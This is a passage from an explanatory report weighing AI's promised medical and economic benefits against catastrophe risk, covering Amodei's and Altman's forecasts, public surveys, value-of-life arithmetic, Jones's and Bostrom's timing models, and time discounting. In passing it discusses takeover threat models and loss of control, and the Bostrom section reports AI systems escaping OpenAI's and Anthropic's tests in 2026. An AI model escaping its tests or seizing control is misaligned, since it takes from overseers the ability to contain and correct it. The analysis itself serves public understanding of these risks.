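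AI's clearest success in science is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins and earned two of its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Biologists can now look up a predicted shape that might once have taken years of laboratory work to find. Knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards developing a drug, which must still pass trials in people.

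### The promised benefits and their dates

The best-known account of what AI might do for medicine is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist. He predicts that "powerful AI" could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for weeks and can run as millions of copies, which is a higher standard than advanced AI has to meet.

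He starts from the claim that much of the progress in biology comes from a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, such as new microscopes or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks many of these could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that talent is scarce. Millions of AIs working as expert researchers might therefore make such discoveries ten times as often.

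Amodei does not expect progress to be a hundred times as fast, because cells grow at their own pace and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He accepts that clinical trials will also take time, but argues that they are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect any benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in about nine months. If he is right, most cancer could disappear, Alzheimer's could become preventable and human lifespan could double to about 150 years. He says he did not use a rigorous method to draw up this list.

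The coding evidence gives some reason for doubt, since an enormous increase in one kind of work produced a small increase in finished products. Amodei would answer that powerful AI could also do the work that now slows progress, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots. That would remove some bottlenecks, but patients in a trial would still have to take a drug for long enough to show whether it worked.

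The dates depend on when powerful AI arrives. In 2024 Amodei thought this might happen as early as 2026, so the new cures might come by:

2026 + 5 to 10 years = 2031 to 2036

In January 2026 he still thought powerful AI could arrive in as little as one to two years, which would put the cures between 2032 and 2038. If powerful AI arrives in 2045, the same reasoning gives 2050 to 2055. Anyone who counts on these cures in the 2030s must therefore also expect powerful AI within a few years.

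In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expected systems that could produce new insights to arrive in 2026 and thought robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. He wrote that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, and that with good government this abundance could in theory give people anything else they wanted. "New insights" and "abundant" are too vague for anyone to check these forecasts properly.

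Economists expect much less, even from very capable AI. Karger and colleagues asked several groups to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks and completes years of research in months or days. In that scenario, economists forecast annual economic growth of 3.5%, compared with 2.5% overall. After 20 years at the higher rate, an economy would be about 21% larger than at the lower rate, a big gain but one with precedents in the decades after the Second World War. National income is a poor measure of the value of a cure for cancer, so the forecast does not refute Amodei's medical predictions.

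### The consistency argument

The promised benefits suggest a simple objection to anyone who treats AI's benefits as near and its dangers as remote:

1. The largest benefits require AI far more capable than today's.
2. The gravest dangers require AI of about the same capability.
3. If that AI is near enough for the benefits to count now, it is also near enough for the dangers to count now.

Amodei's own writing supports the second step. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his 2026 essay on the risks, he says the AI that raises "civilizational concerns" for him is the powerful AI of his earlier essay, and he repeats the definition almost word for word. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing around 2027. Such a country might cure diseases, but he thinks it would also have a fairly good chance of taking over the world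 if it chose to.

The danger could even arrive before the benefits. Amodei allows five to ten years for the cures, because scientists have to make discoveries and test them, whereas a hostile system could start doing harm as soon as it was capable enough. If powerful AI came in 2028, people might face the danger from that year but see the full medical benefits only between 2033 and 2038. Altman similarly suggests that developers first solve the alignment problem, making sure that AI reliably does what people want in the long run, and then concentrate on giving everyone cheap access to superintelligence. On that plan, a problem that the sceptic leaves to later generations has to be solved before most people benefit.

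*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Altman went further in July 2026 and thought the singularity, a period of runaway technological progress, had begun. It also reports that an expert disputed that the Hugging Face break-in proved this. Anyone who agrees with Altman and expects the benefits soon has little reason to call the dangers distant.

It is inconsistent to promise that AI will cure cancer in the 2030s, as a reason to develop it quickly now, while treating extinction as a problem for people in the 2100s. This objection does not apply to everyone who wants to leave the danger for later. In 2016 Ng looked forward to safer roads and real-time translation, neither of which requires advanced AI, so he could consistently expect them soon and catastrophe much later. Someone who thinks advanced AI is a century away can also consistently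 regard both the great cures and the great dangers as remote.

Anyone who expects an AI takeover within a few years because AI is improving so quickly cannot dismiss the cures Amodei describes merely because they would need equally capable AI. They could still argue that the takeover would come first or that the cures would take longer than he thinks.

### The reply that catastrophe needs more

Defenders of the contrast can reasonably reply that many benefits need only modest or specialised systems and arrive gradually. AI can improve breast screening without being able to do everything a doctor does, and each improvement helps some patients. A catastrophe, however, requires several further things to go wrong after powerful AI arrives, much like the steps in Ng's Senate calculation.

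Amodei partly agrees. He rejects the claim that training will inevitably make AI seek power, because he thinks that it relies on a vague theory about incentives and that real models behave in more varied ways than the theory assumes. He still sees a real risk, because developers cannot fully control their models and some strange behaviour could be both persistent and destructive. He thinks the odds of overcoming the dangers are good if people act decisively and carefully.

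These further conditions make a catastrophe less likely, but they do not necessarily make it later. Suppose there is a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives by 2035. If it does, suppose it has a 60% chance of bringing the great cures and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe:

cures: 0.50 × 0.60 = 30%

catastrophe: 0.50 × 0.04 = 2%

If the chance that it arrives by 2035 is 10%, the chance of the cures falls to 6% and that of the catastrophe to 0.4%. The cures remain 15 times as likely, because a lower chance of arrival reduces both in the same proportion. Someone who believes these numbers has good reason to expect cures rather than catastrophe, but that reason doesn't depend on how distant either one is. It rests on the estimate that, if it arrives, the cures have a 60% chance and the catastrophe 4%.

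Richards and colleagues argue that an AI could not survive without people until robots ran the mines and power stations. If so, a catastrophe that killed everyone might come decades after powerful AI. A permanent loss of control might come sooner, since an AI that still needed people could keep them working for it. The promised benefits also depend on slow steps, including clinical trials, building factories and, for Altman's abundance, good government.

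If today's benefits come from modest systems, people can have many of them without rushing to build advanced AI. A hospital could keep using its screening system even if every company stopped building more powerful general models. Coding tools are harder to separate from advanced AI because they run on the general models that companies are racing to improve, but developers could keep using the current tools during a pause. So the reply fairly defends today's benefits, but it weakens them as a reason to build far more capable AI quickly.

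### How the public dates benefits and dangers

Surveys can provide evidence on whether people generally see AI's benefits as near and its dangers as distant. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of 51,993 Americans, which YouGov carried out in November and December 2025. Respondents chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17, and 48% included curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's. They rated 20 possible harms, and 64% were worried about job losses, 56% about becoming unable to think for themselves without AI and 52% about misinformation. Fewer worried about AI "going rogue" than about criminals using it. The percentages for hopes and fears are not comparable, because respondents could choose only three hopes but could say they were worried about any number of harms.

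So the most popular hope was for a benefit that may need much more capable AI, while the most common fears were of things that could happen with today's systems. This is nearly the reverse of the usual contrast between distant dangers and present benefits. But Anthropic doesn't report asking when people expected these things to happen, so Americans may have expected the cures soon as well.

*When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a Swedish survey that asked people whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, if they said yes, in what period. Of a random sample of 4,046 adults invited, 1,026 took part between June and October 2024. The last column below shows the share of those who said yes who expected the development within ten years.

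| Development | Expect it at some point | Expect it within 10 years | Share of believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% | 57.3% | 69% |
| Very large rise in unemployment | 40.9% | 27.8% | 68% |
| Major improvement in living standards | 40.3% | 20.2% | 50% |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% | 27.8% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 33.9% | 9.5% | 28% |
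| AI that does every job as well as people (AGI) | 28.4% | 13.1% | 46% |

Medical breakthroughs were by far the most widely expected development, and the most common estimate was 6 to 10 years. But people who expected harm to jobs or democracy thought it would come just as soon, and sooner than others expected better living standards. Only superintelligence beyond human control fits the idea of a distant danger, as about a third of those who expected it placed it more than 20 years away. In the detailed results, the most common estimate among those who expected AGI at all was 6 to 10 years, chosen by 8.3% of respondents. Only 5.4% chose more than 20 years, although the paper's summary also places AGI in that period.

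Two-thirds of the Swedes surveyed said that AI would not lead to superintelligence beyond human control. Their calm about the gravest danger therefore reflects a belief that it will not happen, rather than that it is far off. The survey asked about whole jobs, which may have made respondents more doubtful about AGI, as it seems to have done in the AI Impacts surveys. Only a quarter of those invited replied, and both public opinion and AI may have changed considerably since 2024.

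The answers also give some support to the consistency argument. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that, among Swedes who expected both the benefits and the danger, those who expected medical breakthroughs sooner also tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence sooner. The correlation was 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match. For living standards and superintelligence, it was 0.53. Some people may choose early dates for everything, which would produce the same pattern.

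## Weighing benefits to people now alive against a catastrophe in their lifetime

Advanced AI would matter a great deal even to someone who gives no weight to people not yet born, since most forecasts put it within the lifetime of most people now alive, and it might cure their diseases or kill them. Whether to develop it faster or more slowly would depend on how likely each outcome is and on what people would have to give up to change those odds.

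### The price of a small chance of death

Governments often decide how much to spend on reducing small risks of death, such as those on the roads. Economists ask people what they would pay for more safety, or look at how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average. That total is called the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million as its main figure for 2021, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

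Suppose a catastrophe would kill everyone in the United States, which has about 340 million people, and some measure would cut the chance of it by 0.1 percentage points:

0.001 × 340 million = 340,000 expected lives

340,000 × $11.8 million = about $4 trillion

"Expected" here means averaged over the possible outcomes. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the measure makes no difference, and in the remaining one it saves everybody. The $4 trillion total comes to $11,800 per person, ten times what each would pay to avoid a risk of 1 in 10,000. Many people could not afford that, so the total is only a rough guide. If each life were valued at $7 million, it would be $2.4 trillion.

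Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, use this method to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. Combining Ord's estimates for the three, they put an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe within the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade and, in their judgement, cut the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

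Their calculation is deliberately cautious. They count a catastrophe as killing 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, so each American's risk falls by only about 0.055 percentage points. In a population of 330 million, that saves 181,500 expected lives, worth $1.27 trillion at the lowest official value. They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount it at 7% a year:

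$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, so the benefit to them alone is about $517 billion, still more than the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more realistic. Using that figure, along with the main official value of a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

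Most of the money would go on pandemics. AI safety and governance would take at most $10 billion, and on the cautious assumptions this spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. Shulman and Thornley argue only that the whole set of measures would plausibly prevent a catastrophe in one out of every thousand worlds that fit the evidence we have, and they do not show that the AI spending would lower the risk by the amount needed.

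### What is left for longtermism to do

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to rely on ordinary cost-benefit arguments in politics. When spending passes a cost-benefit test, people pay for little more than their own safety. The strongest longtermist arguments can justify almost any sacrifice. A government that acted on them might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies, and voters would soon remove it.

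They also think that the ordinary test would achieve almost as much as a longtermist policy, because the best measures come first and later ones add less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered germ escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then destroys civilisation. The total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance remove 0.5 percentage points. An early-warning system that halves the second chance would remove 0.5 points on its own, but only 0.25 once the laboratories are safer.

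Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a small role. Some projects, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for most people now alive. In their view, the government should fund these only as far as citizens are willing to pay for them. If each American were willing to give $5 a year, that would provide $1.65 billion annually.

The argument that later measures add less is persuasive for research and monitoring. It is weaker for slowing down AI development, which could lower the risk substantially but might cost people now alive far more than $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures, and a cost-benefit test for delay must include those losses.

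### Faster growth against the risk of extinction

In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025), he assumes that people will build AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

Both papers use a standard formula for how well off a person is in a year in which they consume c:

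u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The constant ū makes being alive worth something in itself. The second term is the benefit of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises, like η in the Ramsey rule. When γ is 1, this term becomes the logarithm of c. A higher γ also makes people more averse to risking what they have.

In the simplest version of the first model, a planner runs AI for some number of years and then stops for good. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, but each year brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. One more year is worthwhile as long as the extra consumption is worth more than the added risk to life. The planner should therefore stop when a year of life becomes worth this many times a year's consumption:

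10% ÷ 1% = 10

Suppose a year of life is worth six years' consumption at the start. As people get richer, they have more to lose and gain less from further growth, so the ratio rises towards 10. If γ is 1, it rises slowly, and the planner runs AI for 40 years, making people about 55 times as rich and accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%.

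Jones also considers AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a one-time risk, at the start, of killing everyone. The last two columns below show the largest such risk worth accepting for a person who can expect to live another 40 years, if growth without AI would be 2%. The first of these columns is for AI that leaves the length of life unchanged, and the second is for AI that doubles the remaining 40 years to 80.

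| γ | Years of running AI | Total risk over those years | Largest single risk, same lifespan | Largest single risk, 80 years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 33% | 32% | 76% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 5% | 53% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 2% | 51% |

If AI only makes people richer, how much risk is worth taking depends heavily on γ, and anyone who thinks a second fortune is worth much less than the first should accept little risk. Longer lives change this, because an extra decade of life doesn't lose its value the way an extra car does, and it can be weighed directly against the years a catastrophe would take away. Jones calls it surprising that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

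The results also depend on 10% growth, but the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only 3.5%, even with very capable AI. At that rate the planner would stop when a year of life was worth 3.5 times a year's consumption. It is already worth six times, so the planner would never start. Someone who values only present people's incomes should therefore be very cautious about AI, and the argument for accepting a large risk comes from the hope of longer lives.

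### How much to spend on making AI safer

Jones's second paper starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's income, by working and shopping less, in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. If AI brings a 1% risk of death and a life is worth $10 million, each person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to remove the risk entirely, which is more than the average annual income of $85,000. Spread over 20 years, that would be about 5% of income a year.

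No amount of money is likely to remove the whole risk, so Jones adds a formula for what spending achieves. If people spend x on safety, the chance of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α is how effectively spending removes it. In his main case, the risk is 1%, realised after ten years. Half of it is removable, and spending a year's national income would eliminate half of that half. People choose x to balance the consumption they give up against the longer life they can expect.

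With these figures, and giving no weight to future generations, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of its income on AI safety every year for a decade, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%. He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income. In 65% of the runs it was at least 1%, or nearly $300 billion a year, and in 33% it was zero.

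However, the main result in the March 2025 version of the paper fails a simple check. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, and the gain is a cut of 0.33 percentage points in the risk of death:

cost: 1.58 × $85,000 = about $134,000 per person

gain: 0.0033 × $10 million = about $33,000 per person

The cost is four times the gain, apparently because the model mixes units, measuring the value of life in years of consumption but income in ten-year periods. Measuring both in years makes each life count for a tenth as much in the formula. On Jones's main assumptions, the best choice is then to spend nothing, and 15.8% becomes the right answer for a risk of 10% instead of 1%. The same problem would affect the average of 8.1%. Jones said in an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026) that he could not give the exact number.

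Safety spending may still be worthwhile despite the correction, because its value depends on how much the first few billion dollars achieve, and Jones's main case is very pessimistic about this. By his formula, $400 billion would cut the risk by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect at least 20 times that reduction from the same sum, although their estimate also covers pandemics and nuclear war. They put spending on reducing catastrophic risks from AI at less than $100 million a year, and at that level some inexpensive and useful work is probably still undone. Neither estimate of the reduction is based on measurements, and it is hard to see how AI safety could usefully absorb hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A much larger figure makes more sense if "spending" includes income lost by slowing AI down, as it did for COVID-19.

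### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 60 million a year. If advanced AI would bring cures that prevented all these deaths, each year's delay in building it would mean another 60 million deaths. This is the strongest reason for speed, and it rests on the interests of people now alive, many of whom are already ill.

A delay can also save lives if people use it to make AI safer. With 8 billion people alive, a year's delay breaks even when it cuts the chance of killing everyone by:

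60 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.75 percentage points

If the risk is 10% and a year of research would reduce it to 9%, the delay saves 80 million expected lives and loses 60 million. If research would reduce the risk only to 9.5%, the delay saves 40 million, fewer than it loses. On these assumptions, when the risk is below 0.75%, a year of delay cannot save more lives than it loses.

Few people expect AI to end all deaths at once, and the break-even point falls in proportion to the deaths it would prevent. Counting years of life also makes a difference, because most people who die are old. Suppose a cure gives each of them 10 more years, while the average person killed in a catastrophe would lose 40:

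(60 million × 10) ÷ (8 billion × 40) = 0.19 percentage points

| What AI would do | Cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Prevent all deaths | 0.75 points |
| Prevent half of them | 0.375 points |
| Prevent a tenth of them | 0.075 points |
| Prevent all deaths, with 10 years gained each time | 0.19 points |
| End ageing, so that everyone could live for centuries | 0.75 points |

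The last row returns to 0.75 because a person who dies just before ageing ends loses as many years as anyone else. The calculation leaves out pain and poverty that AI might relieve sooner, and including them would raise the break-even point. It also leaves out cures that scientists would find without advanced AI, and including those would lower it.

Option value is a less clear reason to wait here than it was with the dam and the valley, because someone who dies of cancer during a delay permanently loses the chance of a cure. Anyone who asks for a delay for the sake of people now alive therefore has to say what the delay would achieve.

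### Superintelligence as a risky operation

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), makes the most detailed case for accepting the risk. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI catastrophe a serious subject. In the new paper he considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition, where the patient may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

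He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. At that age the chance of dying is about 0.07% a year, which would give an average of 1,400 years. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, superintelligence raises life expectancy when:

(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

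Life expectancy would rise at any risk below about 97%, or below 33% if success brought only 20 extra years. These are break-even points, and Bostrom does not recommend accepting a risk that high. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. At a 97% risk, everyone in the group would also almost certainly die, however high their average life expectancy.

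The more realistic question is how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The table gives Bostrom's answers for several starting levels of risk and speeds of progress, before he adds discounting or risk aversion.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 7 months |
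| 20% | Launch at once | Wait 8 months | Wait 2.6 years |
| 50% | Launch at once | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 3.9 years |
| 80% | Wait 14.3 years | Wait 13.8 years | Wait 4.6 years |

The percentages at the top are shares of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10% takes a risk of 20% to 18%. The longest waits come when the starting risk is very high or when research reduces the risk by a moderate amount. If research barely reduces the risk, waiting is pointless, and if research reduces it a great deal, a short wait is enough.

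These waits are too short, because Bostrom assumes that people die at a constant rate. An average of 40 more years of life then requires a death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. That would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Most people alive today will die several decades from now, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, using today's actual death rate in his formula lengthens the best wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The best wait should be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since any fixed group of people dies faster as it ages, but still much longer than 8 months. If the starting risk is 5%, launching at once is still best.

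Bostrom's more elaborate models separate the wait before a system is finished from the wait between finishing it and releasing it widely. Researchers probably learn most about safety when they can test the finished system, so he expects the risk to fall very quickly in the first few months after it is finished and more slowly after that. In one example, where the system is five years away and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to finish it and then pause for about nine months before releasing it widely. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This advice depends on developers being able to hold a finished system safely. The escapes from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in 2026 make that difficult to assume about a far more capable system.

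He also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might move development into secret military projects, or never end. Chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause, making progress dangerously abrupt once the pause ended. For these reasons, he says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old gains from a year's delay if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.07 percentage points. An 85-year-old, whose chance of dying within the year is roughly one in ten, would need a cut of about ten points. Bostrom adds that people who are poor or in pain have less to lose and more to gain, so giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. But half of the world's people are under about 31, and most of them face a yearly risk of death well below the average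 of 0.75%. A majority could therefore benefit from a delay that causes more deaths than it prevents.

### Replies to Bostrom and the case for acceleration

Much of the criticism concerns what Bostrom leaves out. In the comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader objected that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end, as well as long and healthy lives for themselves. Bostrom replied that he had considered families. Grandparents may want to delay superintelligence for their grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want to hurry it for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out.

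Another reader said that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The reader also thought it made no sense to base public decisions on a view that is indifferent to extinction as long as everyone now alive is happy. Bostrom, who does not claim that this view is correct, answered that it is worth working out what each plausible view implies, and that governments in practice spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations.

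How much most people care about humanity's future is partly an empirical question. A defender of Bostrom's approach pointed to falling birth rates, and to a study by Schubert and colleagues in which most participants did not find extinction uniquely bad. But Shulman and Thornley report that the share of participants in that study who judged extinction uniquely bad, compared with a disaster that kills nearly everyone, rose from 23% to 50% when the researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences. It reached 77% when the researchers also asked them to suppose that life in the future would be much better. If people now alive care about humanity's future, a calculation of their interests should include that concern, and it would favour more caution than Bostrom's models do.

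The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58, so under Bostrom's models he would have more reason than most people to hurry, but he is afraid that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. A person who thinks the risk is high and has some hope that time would reduce it can want a delay even without concern for future generations.

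Individuals and humanity may also want different things. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of launching AI against the other dangers people face while they wait. It concludes that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own survival should accept a higher one. If the few people who decide when to launch are old or ill, or expect a large share of the profits, they may choose a date that suits them better than it suits everyone else.

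Matthew Barnett argues for acceleration more directly than Bostrom does. He co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work. He thinks policy should usually serve the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and that guesses about the next million years should not outweigh their interests. AI could save many of them from disease and poverty, so he regards a pause as a serious harm.

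Barnett is right that a pause could lead to deaths, and people who propose one often fail to count them. But his concern for people now alive is not enough to justify speed, because a catastrophe would kill the same people. If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's pause would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points. To reject every pause, he would have to show that the risk is very small, that a pause would not reduce it, or that AI would save nearly everyone who is now dying. Someone who accepts Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million can reasonably agree with him, but anyone who accepts the 10% given by the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey also needs an argument that more time would do little to make AI safer.

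### Invented probabilities

All these calculations use probabilities that nobody has measured. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses, but no AI has caused an existential catastrophe. A critic may say that multiplying a guess by 8 billion only makes the guess look scientific, and that anyone could justify any policy by choosing a suitable number.

Shulman and Thornley concede that their estimates for AI are the most speculative of the three. Their case for pandemic spending can rest on the record of past pandemics instead, but AI has no comparable record. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 comes about once a century, and one estimate put the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another by 0.2 percentage points is therefore worth $32 billion a year, even if no engineered germ ever threatens civilisation.

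They answer that the estimates need not be accurate as long as the risk exceeds some low value. This works well for cheap measures. A government that refuses to spend $10 billion on AI safety is acting as if the money would lower the risk by less than 1 in 65,000, and it can ask whether it believes that. It may, since on Ng's figure removing the entire risk for a century would save 34 expected American lives, worth about $400 million. The threshold shows how confident a person has to be to reject the spending, but it does not prove that the spending is worthwhile.

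The answer works less well for measures with large downsides, such as a long pause. Whether to wait 8 months or 11 years depends on the starting risk, the speed of safety research and the number of deaths AI would prevent, and a modest change in any of them can reverse the conclusion. People can use the calculations to identify what they disagree about, but nobody should use them to choose a launch date. The 1,400-year lives and the 20% risk are both invented figures, so the lack of data doesn't justify carrying on as usual either.

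### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A related objection is that very small chances of enormous outcomes should not govern policy. Philosophers illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises to come back tomorrow with a fortune. However little you trust him, he can promise a fortune so large that handing over the wallet seems worthwhile on average. A decision rule that would have you accept his offer is flawed.

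The objection is serious for some longtermist arguments, but counting only people now alive removes most of the problem. If 10 million billion people might live in the future, a one in a trillion chance of saving them is worth 10,000 expected lives, and supporters of almost any project could claim that it offers such a chance. If only people now alive count, at most 8 billion lives are at stake, and the same chance is worth less than a hundredth of one life.

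A cut of 1 in 1,000 in the risk is also not tiny by the standards of public policy, since the surveys behind the value of a statistical life often involve risks of 1 in 10,000. A measure against AI catastrophe differs from road safety, however, because by far the most likely result is that it saves nobody. A government that makes roads safer can be almost certain of saving some lives, even though each driver's risk changes very little. A voter may reasonably prefer the more certain good if the expected numbers of lives saved are close. But people buy fire insurance knowing that they will probably never claim, and few of them regard the premium as wasted if they never do.

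Anyone who rejects small chances of vast harm should treat small chances of vast benefit in the same way. Bostrom's 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year lifespan. If superintelligence has only a 1% chance of extending life that far, and otherwise adds nothing to the 40 years people have left, the average after a successful launch is 53.6 years:

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.99 × 40 = 53.6

The break-even risk is then 25%, and that 1% chance still accounts for more than a quarter of the average. Someone who ignores chances that small expects 40 years with or without AI, and so has no reason, on life expectancy alone, to accept any risk from it.

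## How people judge delayed gains and losses

Few people form their opinion of AI by calculating expected lives saved and lost. Impatience, a common explanation for why they neglect its gravest dangers, cannot explain on its own why anyone would treat distant catastrophes differently from distant cures. People who care little about anything far off give less weight to both, as a discount rate does. In most experiments, people discount delayed losses less than delayed gains.

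### Present bias

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. Suppose a woman values everything that is not immediate at 85% of its worth, however long the wait. Offered $100 today or $110 tomorrow, she takes the $100, because the $110 is worth only $93.50 to her. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days, she chooses the $110, because both amounts are delayed and she values them at $85 and $93.50. In both cases she could get an extra $10 by waiting one more day, but she chooses to wait only when that day is a month away.

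Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting*, report that researchers have observed such reversals in people and in pigeons. The usual explanation is hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. One common formula multiplies the value of a reward t years away by:

1/(1 + αt)

The number α (alpha) measures impatience. If α is 1, a reward keeps half its value when it is delayed by one year, a third when delayed by two and a quarter when delayed by three. The first year of delay removes half the value, but the third removes only a quarter of what was left. With a constant discount rate, every year would remove the same share.

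In a 1981 experiment, the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want later instead of $15 now. Frederick and colleagues give the yearly discount rates that the median answers imply.

| Delay | Amount as good as $15 now | Yearly discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | 345% |
| 1 year | $50 | 120% |
| 10 years | $100 | 19% |

Most of this fall in discount rates seems to happen at short delays. When Frederick and colleagues compared the results of many studies and left out those with delays of a year or less, rates no longer fell as delays grew. The psychologist Daniel Read questioned even the early fall. He asked people about a two-year delay and about the three eight-month periods within it. They discounted at about the same rate in each short period, but the three discounts together were larger than the discount for the full two years. People may discount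 more per month when they consider a shorter period.

Discount rates also depend heavily on the size of the reward. In another set of Thaler's questions, about one-year delays, the rate was 139% for $15, 34% for $250 and 29% for $3,000. The steep rates for small sums may therefore not apply to millions of deaths.

Present bias helps explain why people put off precautions. The woman in the example would refuse to pay $90 today to avoid losing $100 next year, because avoiding that loss is worth only $85 to her. She would agree now to pay $90 next year to avoid losing $100 the year after, since she values the payment at $76.50 and the saving at $85. But when next year comes, she will refuse again. Someone who always intends to prepare for AI's dangers later may be doing the same, whereas someone who uses a chatbot gets the benefit at once.

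### Why delayed losses weigh more than delayed gains

Thaler also asked people to imagine a traffic fine and say how much they would pay if they could put it off for three months, a year or three years. Most would pay only a little more in exchange for a delay, much less than if they were as impatient about fines as about prizes. *Are Impulsive Decisions Always Irrational?* (2021) cites his estimate that people discounted gains at three to ten times the rate for losses. According to Frederick and colleagues, many later studies found that a substantial proportion of people would rather take a loss immediately than delay it.

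The difference becomes large over a decade. Suppose people discount gains at 30% a year and losses at 6%. After ten years, the share of its weight that each keeps is:

gain: 1/1.30¹⁰ = 7%

loss: 1/1.06¹⁰ = 56%

A loss ten years away would then weigh almost eight times as much as a gain of the same size. If people thought about AI the way they think about fines, a catastrophe in 2036 would trouble them far more than a cure that year would please them.

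Researchers have tested this pattern, known as the sign effect, in many groups. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022) reports a study of 13,629 people in 61 countries, with sums adjusted to local incomes. In the American version, a person shows the effect by preferring both to receive $500 now rather than $550 in a year and to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. The study tested this and four other departures from constant discounting, including present bias, and found consistent rates of such choices across its sample. Researchers have also found the sign effect in workers (*A systematic review of delay discounting among workers*, 2026) and in cigarette smokers (*Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*).

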